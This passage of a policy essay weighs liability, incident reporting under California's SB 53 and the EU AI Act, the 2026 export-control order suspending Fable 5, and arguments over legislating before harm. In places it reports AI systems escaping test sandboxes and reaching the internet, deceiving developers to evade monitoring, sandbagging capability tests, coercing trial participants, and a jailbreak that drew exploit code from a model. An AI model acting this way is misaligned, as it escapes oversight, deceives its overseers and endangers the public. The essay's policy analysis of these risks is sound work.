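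Neither rule gives a developer much reason to prevent harm that would cost more than it can pay. Weil would therefore charge the developer for catastrophic risk earlier, when its model causes a smaller harm revealing a fault that could also cause a catastrophe.

*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages to Mitigate* gives the example of an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces them into taking part. Some of them fall ill and sue. Weil would add punitive damages, meaning damages on top of compensation, for the catastrophe that the developer risked. Each claimant's share would be

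S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from disasters too large for anyone to collect damages. CP is the claimant's own compensation, and CT is the total expected compensation for harm from the system. EP measures how closely the catastrophic risk is tied to this kind of injury. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1, and if they reduce that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of this measure across all injuries that can lead to compensation. The last fraction raises damages for injuries that come from the same fault as the catastrophic risk, so a developer gains less from hiding the symptoms without fixing the fault.

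Weil supposes that the system created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. If a court valued 8 billion lives at $10 million each, N would be $80 billion. If the last fraction is 1, a patient entitled to 5% of the compensation would receive $4 billion.

Current American law wouldn't allow such a large award to one victim of a bad drug trial. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and Weil acknowledges that there is no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. The Supreme Court has also said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensatory damages are constitutional. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to adopt the plan, but they would still face that constitutional limit.

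The plan also works less well when near misses are rare. Suppose there was only a 10% chance that the fault would cause an injury and a successful lawsuit before it caused a catastrophe. If the developer had to pay $80 billion in that case, its expected payment would be only $8 billion. To raise the expected payment to $80 billion, courts would have to charge $800 billion, again more than most developers could pay. Replying to comments on the plan, Weil accepted that it wouldn't work very well if developers expected few warning shots.

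Someone also has to estimate N. Weil suggests testing whether the model could cause a catastrophe by each possible route and how likely it is to do so, then adding up the expected harms. The jury should consider only what the developer knew or should have known at the time, because an accident makes a fault look more obvious than it was. In a commentary republished by LawAI, Weil answers the objection that nobody can measure such risks by arguing that every programme for reducing AI risk relies on an estimate of them, at least implicitly. That is true, but some programmes need less precision. A regulator can justify requiring good security with a very rough estimate, whereas doubling the estimate in Weil's formula doubles the damages.

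Weil would also require developers to have insurance before training a model, based on the dangerous abilities they expect it to have, and before deploying it, based on the abilities found in tests. Weil hopes this would restrain developers that underrate the risks or don't expect near misses. In practice, the training requirement would be an approval rule run by private insurers, because a developer could train a model only if an insurer would sell it a policy it could afford.

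No insurer could cover the worst cases, so another proposal, described by Oxford Law Blogs (2025), would make developers cover each other. If one company couldn't pay for the harm it caused, its competitors would pay the rest in proportion to how risky each of them was, which a formula could estimate from compute and AI revenue. If a developer with $100 billion in assets did $500 billion of harm, the others would owe the remaining $400 billion, though they might not have that much either. This shared liability would give developers a strong reason to watch each other's safety practices. American nuclear operators have a similar arrangement, under a law that also caps their liability. Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap doesn't limit the harm an accident can do.

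Scholars disagree about how much to rely on liability. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) responded to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who considered liability mainly a way to fill gaps until better regulation arrived. Weil's insurance requirement brings the two positions closer, because both sides would have someone check a dangerous model before it does harm.

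### Liability instead of risk categories

In *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) argue for liability without appealing to catastrophes. They object that the draft EU AI Act started from the vast range of possible AI harms and tried to work back to their causes. The draft required some training data to be "free of errors and complete", which they consider unrealistic. It also relied on human overseers, who are often too slow to prevent harm and can't check everything a system does. A company might learn to satisfy such rules without making its system safer.

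One proposal would replace the complicated rules for high-risk AI with a duty to correct unlawful results quickly, backed by liability. To meet that duty, a company would have to know what data its system used and how to retrain it.

Kretschmer and colleagues assign liability according to who can best prevent the problem. If a car park uses AI to read licence plates and the country changes its plate design, the system's developer should be liable for not updating it. The car park is responsible if drivers get in with fake plates. For a chatbot that its developer keeps updating, the developer and the company offering it to the public should be jointly liable for failing to guard against manipulation, so both might have to pay in the blackout case. For an open-source model, liability should fall first on whoever adapts it. This is sensible when a business adapts the model, but would do little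 against a criminal gang.

A duty to correct mistakes works well for a libellous answer or a biased credit score, but it does little for the two people who died in the blackout. Kretschmer and colleagues accept that some AI applications may have a risk profile like nuclear technology's, and that society may want to prohibit some systems in advance. They argue well against detailed advance rules for everyday AI, but give little reason not to check the few largest training runs.

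### What developers must report

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds:

- Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident.
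- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Fines under the law can reach $1 million per violation, according to CalMatters (2025), which is a small amount for a company that trains frontier models.

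The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The EU's voluntary code of practice adds reporting deadlines.

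| Event | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| A loss of control kills someone | 15 days | 10 days |
| An attack using the model seriously and irreversibly disrupts a power grid | 15 days, if a catastrophic risk has materialised | 2 days |
| Thieves take the weights, but nobody is hurt | No report required | 5 days |
| A model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but does no harm | 15 days, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | No specific deadline |

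California's SB 53 leaves a serious gap for stolen weights. A thief with a copy of a dangerous model could spend months preparing an attack before the developer had to report the theft. The 24-hour rule doesn't help, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents.

The EU definition has a different gap. It requires an incident to lead to one of the listed harms, so it may not cover a model that escapes its developer's control but does nothing serious before someone stops it. The code narrows this gap by including serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of weights. But if a model almost helped a user make a pathogen before staff noticed, that would probably not count as an incident.

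Whether the incidents of 2026 were reportable depends on these definitions. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so California's first and third triggers wouldn't apply, and the damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI would have had to report it only if the models had deceived the company in the way the fourth trigger describes. Under the EU code, the attack looks more like a reportable cybersecurity breach. In April, a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message. KQED reports that the model did so and then found a way to reach the wider internet. California's exception for tests might cover this, even though the model did more than the researcher had asked.

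A better law would require developers to report near misses, which can reveal a danger before it causes harm. American aviation has collected such reports since 1976, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake can usually avoid a penalty. Similar protection might help with AI, because a developer's report could otherwise be used as evidence against it in a lawsuit.

The public can't yet tell how well California's system works. SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish anonymised summaries until January 2027. The office reviews the reports and can pass them to other parts of government, but SB 53 gives it no power to make a developer fix anything. The system also depends on the developer noticing the incident, because the 15 days to report it don't start until then.

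### Switching a model off

A hosted model runs on computers that the developer controls or rents, so the developer can refuse all requests, or block only one customer or one kind of question.

After a developer publishes a model's weights, it can take down its own copy and ask other websites to do the same, and cloud companies can refuse to run the model. None of this affects copies people have already downloaded. A court can order the developer to pay damages for harm done with those copies, but not to retrieve ones it can't find.

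### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government forced two hosted models off the market within hours. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It also gave selected partners Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. On Friday 12 June at 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models Looks Increasingly* reports that Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

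Legally, the letter imposed a licence requirement rather than a recall. After Bloomberg published it on 16 June, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identified it as an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a particular company confidentially that it now needs an export licence. According to Just Security, the department had regularly sent such letters about computer chip exports to China. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

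The letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards so that it identified software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one.

The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, compared it to making a cyber weapon usable. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports Sacks's account that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic called the finding narrow and the flaws minor. It tested eight other models, some much weaker, and all could produce the same demonstration. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 removed very little danger, though Anthropic had an obvious interest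 in that conclusion. A developer could use the same kind of test in court to argue that its model had not caused an attack.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked more harmless programming requests. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were back the next day. DW reports that Lutnick, in his letter lifting the restrictions, cited Anthropic's agreement to look for and address security risks. Anthropic also promised government experts more access to future models before release.

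The order's legal basis was doubtful. One of the rules in the letter concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered foreigners from every country. It is also unclear whether someone who sends a question to a hosted model receives an export, because the weights stay on the company's servers and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law might not cover it. A company sued over the order on 23 June. In July, the official in charge of export controls told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

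R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. That seems wrong for hosted models, since the developer's computers are a chokepoint and this order worked by midnight. It is right about published weights, so a similar order against a published model would have little practical effect. It would also have a weak legal basis, because the export rules exempt software that is already widely available.

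A power to switch models off is useful, but the government used it here without explaining itself or setting a standard that other developers could follow. Many businesses had built the models into their products and lost access without notice. The order also excluded foreign employees at Anthropic who might have helped fix the problem. Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe models, but wants a statute with a fair and transparent process.

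### What reactive tools do well

Testers, including the US government and UK AISI, had spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards before its release. The dispute still arose within three days of release, over a technique that Anthropic then had to block. Millions of users will try things that no test team has thought of, and a regulator that waits can base its decision on what went wrong in an actual incident, without having to forecast what a model might do.

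Liability also covers harms that no one listed in advance. SB 1047 focused on weapons and attacks on infrastructure, so a developer assessing a model under that bill would have had no reason to check whether a chatbot might encourage a vulnerable user to commit suicide. The families could sue anyway, because ordinary negligence law already applied to chatbots. Liability doesn't need a compute threshold that goes out of date, either. An article in Lawfare warns that the technology may have changed by the time regulators understand a system well enough to write a rule for it.

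Reactive tools also leave most harmless work alone. In the example of ten training runs, a rule requiring every developer to take the precaution wasted $18 billion on the nine safe runs. Under liability, the developers of those nine would pay nothing for harm and could decide which precautions were worthwhile. This is a large advantage if dangerous models are rare and the harm they do is small enough to pay for.

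### Harms that defeat them

Reactive tools would work well against a rise in AI-assisted fraud. There would be many incidents to learn from, victims could sue, and a developer could improve its safeguards before the losses became enormous. These tools would work poorly against an engineered pandemic. The first reportable incident might be the outbreak itself, and switching off the model would not stop the virus. Investigators might never find out which model had helped, and if they did, the developer couldn't pay for the damage. Liability would also fail if an AI system killed everyone or took control of the government, because there would be no one left to bring a case or no court to hear it.

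Between these extremes, much depends on whether smaller failures come before a large one and whether the developer still controls the model. If a hosted model causes a series of minor blackouts, people have a chance to act before a major one. If a criminal is running the same model on their own computers, people may get the same warning but have no way to stop the model.

Fear of liability can influence a developer even before it trains a model. A developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to leave dangerous biological material out of the training data or to book enough chips for good monitoring. This incentive weakens once the possible harm exceeds what the developer owns.

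Fear of liability can also make a developer less willing to look for danger. Suppose an internal study before training would show that the planned model could probably attack power grids. The developer would then have to pay for better safeguards or risk the study being used as evidence after a blackout. If it never does the study, victims will find it harder to prove that it should have known of the danger. Ramakrishnan considers this a serious defect of relying on liability alone, because society depends on developers to discover many of the risks, and concludes that government bodies or neutral experts must make sure that developers investigate. A legal duty to assess each large training run before it starts would partly ensure this, because a developer could no longer protect itself in court by choosing not to find out.

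## Whether to legislate before serious harm has been shown

Before a legislature requires developers to assess every large training run, it has to decide whether it knows enough to pass a law at all. When California debated SB 1047 in 2024, no AI model had caused a catastrophe, and most of the bill's supporters agreed that existing models couldn't. They wanted a law in place before the next models arrived, while many opponents wanted to see those models before legislating.

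### The case for waiting

Dean Ball's *The Timing of AI Regulation* (2024) called California's SB 1047 premature. Ball, a policy analyst who later wrote much of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argued that legislators were "stabbing in the dark" and could instead wait to see whether future models proved dangerous, then write a law about the dangers that had appeared. Strong evidence of danger would also push the federal government to act, and he thought it better suited than California to regulating frontier AI. If AI progress stalled instead, as it has before, waiting would have avoided the burden of an unnecessary law.

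Ball's opponents replied that by the time the evidence arrived, it would be too late. He answered that they had to believe three things at once:

1. Models will leap from doing little harm to being able to cause a catastrophe.
2. Someone will fail to control such a model. A developer might publish it or guard it badly, a competitor might publish an equivalent, or a malicious group might train its own.
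3. Governments will do nothing while this happens, probably over 6 to 18 months.

He found the leap believable, especially in hacking, where the damage depends on the target as well as the attacker's skill. He thought a failure of control unlikely, because companies that host their models can watch for misuse and cut off the user. He didn't believe that governments would stay indifferent, because in the pandemic the federal government had taken radical control of the economy and daily life within weeks.

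If the three beliefs were independent and each had an even chance of being true, the chance of all three being true would be only one in eight, which would still be an alarming chance of catastrophe. But the beliefs tend to be true together, because a sudden leap also gives companies less time to prepare controls and governments less time to react.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell collect similar calls for evidence but disagree with them. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that nobody has past data for calibrating estimates of catastrophic risk. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, opposed any new kind of regulation until people understood what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems.

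Casper and colleagues also put Governor Gavin Newsom in this camp, but his reasons for vetoing SB 1047 were more mixed. Newsom (2024) objected to choosing models by their cost and compute. He argued that a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

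Newsom agreed with the bill's author, Scott Wiener, that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". But he rejected a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He didn't define the phrase, but it most naturally means a study of how fast models are gaining particular abilities and where that will lead. Researchers could complete such a study before any model had hurt anyone, so he was asking for better evidence, but not necessarily evidence of harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which he commissioned from experts after the veto, drew on modelling and simulation as well as empirical research and history.

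Leicht thinks rules written for one technical approach soon fail to fit the next, and finds the clearest example in the EU. The drafters of the AI Act began with AI systems in use, then added rules for general-purpose models at the last minute. Developers then changed their methods again, and the EU had to adjust the rules through a code of practice. Even liability, which seems independent of any technical approach, is easier to apply to ordinary software than to an agent that acts on its own. Leicht admitted in 2025 to having no strong answer if the US government asked for an ideal AI policy.

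However, Leicht doesn't recommend waiting for harm. Effects on jobs, growth and safety may become visible only after a new method has sharply raised AI abilities, which could be too late. Leicht supports transparency rules now and opposed a federal ban on state AI laws. His argument therefore gives a reason to delay comprehensive rules but little reason to delay narrow ones.

### The case against waiting

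The International AI Safety Report, written by about a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this problem an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary. If it waits for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared, and some harms may become impossible to prevent. The dilemma is worst when AI abilities jump suddenly, because a catastrophe may then happen before there is good evidence of the risk.

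A good safety record can mislead people. Casper and colleagues point to the space shuttle Challenger, which had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986. Those successes contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings. Yet even if every launch had a 10% chance of disaster, there would still have been a 39% chance of nine successes in a row.

Waiting for evidence also favours the companies that control it. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the technical choices behind it, so outside researchers couldn't learn from them. AI companies also produce or pay for much of the research that legislators would consult. Casper and colleagues found that an article calling for evidence-based AI policy didn't disclose the industry ties of five of its seventeen authors. One of the five was Meta's vice president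 of AI research.

Some people compare demands for more evidence before regulating AI with the tobacco industry's long campaign to delay regulation. S. J. Green, who helped run that campaign as head of research at British American Tobacco, later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". The comparison is a good reason to ask who benefits from a demand for more evidence, but it doesn't show that the demand is wrong. By the 1960s researchers had linked smoking to cancer in large studies of smokers, whereas in 2024 there had been no AI catastrophe for researchers to study.

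Governments need time to act on evidence once they have it. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) notes that Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023. Even after a law passes, recruiting scarce experts and setting up secure testing can take years.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the timing of the warning. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a future model will do 200 billion dollars of damage. A law passed now would cost 5 billion and prevent half the damage. A law passed after a warning would be better aimed, so it would prevent 80% and cost only 3 billion. Legislators would pass this later law only if the danger was real, which makes its expected cost 0.3 billion. If *q* is the chance that a real danger gives enough warning for the later law to take effect, the expected gains in billions are

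law now: 0.1 × 0.5 × 200 − 5 = 5

waiting: 0.1 × 0.8 × 200 × *q* − 0.3 = 16*q* − 0.3.

If legislators can't improve the early law, waiting is better when *q* is more than about 33%. If a timely warning lets them amend it to prevent 80% of the damage at no extra cost, the early law is worth 5 + 6*q*, and waiting is better only if *q* is more than 53%. The table gives these break-even values of *q* and those for a larger disaster.

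| Possible damage | Early law can't be improved | Early law can be improved |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | 33% | 53% |
| $1 trillion | 57% | 91% |

The case for waiting is much stronger if early laws are hard to change. Ball told the 80,000 Hours podcast that his big concern was society locking itself in to "some suboptimal dynamic". Winter and Bullock likewise warn that a regulatory approach is often hard to change.

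### Duties that start at a test result

A legislature can pass a law now but have its duties begin only when a model reaches a specified test result. For example, a developer might have to adopt the strictest security once one of its models solves 60% of a set of hacking problems, and until then would only have to run the test. People who doubt the danger lose little by agreeing to this, because the duty never begins if they are right. It also helps those who fear the danger, since they don't have to win another vote after the evidence arrives and nobody can raise the standard of proof in the meantime.

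Leicht thinks that laws whose duties begin at a trigger work badly in practice, though they look elegant in theory. If the trigger is vague, such as an expert panel's judgement, developers can't tell when the duties will begin. If it is an exact test score, developers can manipulate it, for instance by making a model perform worse than it could (sandbagging).

Even if no one cheated, the choice of tools could keep a model's test score below the threshold that triggers the law. A better scaffold nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on software problems, so the same model could score above or below the threshold depending on the scaffold. The law would therefore need independent testers who used the best tools available.

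A trigger can also measure the wrong danger, since a specialised biology model would never set off a hacking test. It can also come too late if one model scores far below the threshold and the next scores far above it. Lowering the threshold gives more time to prepare but imposes the duties on a larger number of harmless models.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a voluntary version of this approach. It led the company to slow work on Astra in 2026, so such a trigger can change what a developer does. But OpenAI itself set the threshold and judged whether the model had reached it.

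Leicht also objects on political grounds that legislators get little credit for a law that does nothing at first and may never do anything. The lack of credit matters less when AI is out of the news, but few people will be pressing for a law then.

### Building knowledge before regulating

Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from *process* regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a required nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to pass process rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence.

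They list fifteen such measures, including registering frontier models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and requiring risk assessments by developers and outsiders. Courts could also compare a developer's safety documents with its competitors', which would discourage perfunctory ones. By this reasoning, a legislature could already require a risk assessment before training, but it would need stronger evidence to require approval, because a regulator could then forbid the training run.

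The article on evidence-based policy that they criticise called for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies. That position is compatible with many of the fifteen measures, so the two groups disagree less than their rhetoric suggests.

Some companies fear that these rules would lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information disclosed under the rules persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work. A more serious problem is that the law may require the wrong information. California's SB 53 is mostly a transparency law, yet Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that it didn't cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. Wiener, who also wrote SB 53, called this a mistake.

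Even accurate reports achieve nothing if officials can't understand them or have no power to respond. Winter and Bullock try to address this with "radical optionality". Governments would avoid overregulating in the short term but spend almost without limit on preparing to regulate well. The argument has four assumptions:

- AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, perhaps within ten years.
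- Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, or how best to manage it.
- A technology with major military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
- Building institutions that can provide this oversight takes years.

If all four are true, money is a minor concern. Winter and Bullock would accept a 95% chance that the money spent on a programme is wasted for a 5% chance that the programme helps. They want governments to collect information from developers, test models, help companies secure their model weights, and hire far more experts. Britain's AI Security Institute gets roughly ten times as much funding as its American counterpart, and they think even that is far too little.

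Winter and Bullock expect the burden on companies to be small. Under one abandoned federal proposal, about five companies would each have had to send the government an email every few months. Audits would cost more, though they think good design could keep the burden fairly low.

Winter and Bullock would also let an agency update legal definitions, because a statute is slow to change. Their example is SB 1047's cost threshold of $100 million. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model, having apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. The bill would have missed this powerful model, which anyone could download, but it would still have covered the most expensive runs. Winter and Bullock therefore go too far in concluding that the threshold would have been more or less obsolete.

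Radical optionality has no fixed trigger for regulation. Governments would regulate "when and if it becomes clear that regulation is needed", so officials would still face the evidence dilemma, though with more information. They might also act too early because they had the means to. Winter and Bullock want elected officials to supervise the agencies closely. They chose not to propose radically expanding emergency powers because a government could abuse them. In a sudden crisis, a well-prepared government might therefore know what to do but lack the legal power to do it.

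### What the events of 2026 changed

Ball was right that governments would react. In spring 2026 the White House intervened in the release of Anthropic's Mythos, and in June it forced Fable 5 off the market. But the Mythos intervention had no basis in law and no concrete thresholds, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, which quotes Ball calling the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". The federal government acted quickly, but without the better-informed and better-aimed law that waiting was supposed to produce.

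The attack on Hugging Face fits Ball's argument less well. When he considered whether companies would lose control of models they hosted, he discussed customers misusing them, but not a model breaking out while its developer was testing it.

Ball still seems to hold his general view. In June, a few weeks before the attack, he said that "we're living in the world that I figured" and that he had expected models with "scary cyber capabilities" by late 2025 or early 2026 (Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*). He was about to lead a policy team at OpenAI. He spoke favourably of states experimenting with transparency laws, and warned that companies would increasingly make their most important decisions before release, when rules about deployment don't apply. He was more sympathetic to some early rules than he had been in 2024. But he was also deeply worried about government monopolising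 frontier AI, and the improvised interventions had given him new reasons to worry.

Newsom went further in September 2026, when he ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). His administration published its recommendations on 18 November. "California isn't waiting until it is too late," Newsom said in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

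Under these recommendations, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent organisations would test and verify models throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more incidents and have verified plans for containing and shutting down their models. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

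Newsom can claim some consistency, because he said in 2024 that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe. Standards that apply to every company would also meet his objection that SB 1047 ignored small models. But outside testing during training goes further than the final text of SB 1047.

Newsom cites dozens of incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, which is the sort of evidence that supporters of waiting had asked for. But the cap on recursive self-improvement is meant to prevent a loss of control that hasn't happened, so there he now wants to legislate based on a forecast, as the supporters of SB 1047 did.

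Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser who co-wrote the article on evidence-based policy with sixteen others, was one of the four experts who advised on the November report. She may not agree with every recommendation, but she evidently could support evidence-based policy and still help plan mandatory rules. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, who has promised to move quickly, would have to turn most of the plan into law.

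Bullock called the report "excellent" and noted that it included a ban on recursive self-improvement and detailed guidance on emergency shutdown powers, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). Seven months earlier, he and Winter had advised governments to hold back from heavy regulation and had been wary of emergency powers. They had also written that stronger rules could become necessary if dire risks appeared, so he may have concluded that the time for such rules had come. Radical optionality has no fixed trigger, so its supporters can reasonably disagree about when stronger rules are needed.

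Some companies have also moved toward supporting regulation. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) describes "once-hypothetical risks" as now concrete and calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release.

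In December, in *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) endorsed a California bill that could slow AI progress itself. He had supported SB 1047, but he wrote that a year earlier he would not have supported a bill like this one, for fear that the state would apply it clumsily or too harshly. He now considers that risk worth taking, mainly because he thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. Someone who expects slower progress could agree with him about what happened in 2026 and still oppose the bill.

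The incidents don't settle whether California should have enacted SB 1047 in 2024. Warnings came before a catastrophe, as Ball had hoped, and the new recommendations address models escaping during tests. The final bill handled that risk poorly because it exempted evaluation from its duty to assess a model before use, so the duty wouldn't have covered the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. This is some evidence that later rules can be better targeted. But for the next two years, California had no law that clearly required OpenAI to report such an attack.

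The events of 2026 suggest that *q*, the chance of a timely warning in the numerical example, is fairly high for hacking, where models fail in small and visible ways first. They provide very little evidence about *q* for engineered pathogens, so waiting remains riskier there. Requiring developers to assess their models and report near misses would raise *q* for both, so those duties are worth imposing before anyone knows which danger is real.

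## What current laws and bills require, and when

No law in force in the European Union or the United States requires a developer to assess a particular model before training it. The EU comes closest by requiring developers to report the size of a planned training run. American state laws require developers to publish a general safety policy, but their requirements for individual models apply only once staff are using a model or its release is near. A few bills proposed by December 2026 would let a government limit or stop training, but as their sponsors describe them, none requires a written assessment of what a planned model may be able to do.

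A hypothetical training run shows when the duties apply. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue has never trained a model large enough for any of these laws to cover. On 1 February 2027, it decides to train one using 3 × 10^26 operations. Training runs from 1 March to 1 July, and staff begin using the model the day training ends. The developer releases it in Europe and the United States on 1 October.

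The run uses 30 times the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and three times the 10^26 threshold used by California, New York and Illinois. At a steady pace, it passes the EU's threshold around 5 March and the states' around 10 April.

| Regime | First deadline | What the developer owes first | Who can stop the run | Who can stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 15 February | Notice of the run's size | Nobody | The European Commission, within the EU |
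| Illinois's AI Safety Act | Before 1 March | A disclosure statement filed with the state | Nobody, once it has filed | Nobody, once it has filed |
| California's SB 53 | 1 March | A published safety framework | Nobody | Nobody |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 March at the latest | A published safety framework | Nobody | Nobody |
| Federal testing agreements | Before 1 October, if it has signed one | Access to the model | Nobody | Nobody |

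"Nobody" here means that the regime itself gives no official the power. A government may still use another law, as one did with the export-control order against Fable 5.

### Early notice in the EU

Under the AI Act, a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after learning that a model's training will exceed 10^25 operations. The developer in the example learns this on 1 February, so its notice is due on 15 February, two weeks before training starts.

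The deadline depends on when the developer knows how large its training run will be, which leaves some room for delay. A developer that claimed to have finished its estimate on 28 February could wait until 14 March, when the run would have used about three times the EU threshold. The Commission could argue that the company must have known the size of the run when it booked the chips.

The notice doesn't have to predict what the model will be able to do. A developer can, however, use the notice to argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. Making that argument before training would require a forecast, much as SB 1047's exemption did. But a developer will make it only to avoid the duties for high-risk models, so the Commission won't get such forecasts for the training runs that worry it most.

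Those duties include evaluating the model, reducing its risks and keeping it secure. Most large developers have chosen to meet them through the voluntary Code of Practice, although Meta declined to sign it in 2025. A developer that doesn't sign still has the legal duties and must show some other way of meeting them.

A signatory has four weeks from its notice to adopt a safety framework. In the example, the framework is due on 15 March, two weeks after the run starts. The framework must set points during development, defined for instance by compute used, at which the developer will run lighter tests. The developer must also protect the model throughout its life, which the Commission counts from the start of the large pre-training run. The developer can leave the full risk assessment and a report to the Commission until just before release.

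One provision of the Code does say the framework should estimate, where possible, when the developer will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk any of its models has reached so far. This gives the Commission some warning. But the forecast is about the company's future models in general, and the developer doesn't have to connect it to the training run starting on 1 March or decide whether that run is acceptable.

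Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also make a developer restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market, but it has no express power to halt a training run. The Act applies to companies that put models on the European market, so a developer that kept a research prototype in-house in California would probably have very few obligations under it.

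Within those limits, the EU covers more than any American state does. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that the European Commission can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk. This partly answers the complaint that compute thresholds miss small specialised models, though the Commission would normally have to know about such a model before designating it.

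### State laws that begin with the company

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). The statute counts the computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold of 10^26 operations (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence models*), so a developer can't stay below the threshold by doing less pre-training and more reinforcement learning.

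California's law covers anyone who has started training a model and intends to use enough compute to pass its threshold, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). The law first applies to the developer in the example on 1 March, about six weeks before the run passes the threshold.

From then on, the developer must have a published framework, because its revenue exceeds $500 million. The framework has to explain how the developer identifies catastrophic risks, secures unreleased weights, and reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from developing and storing a model, so it covers dangers that arise during training. But the developer doesn't have to apply the framework to this run before starting it.

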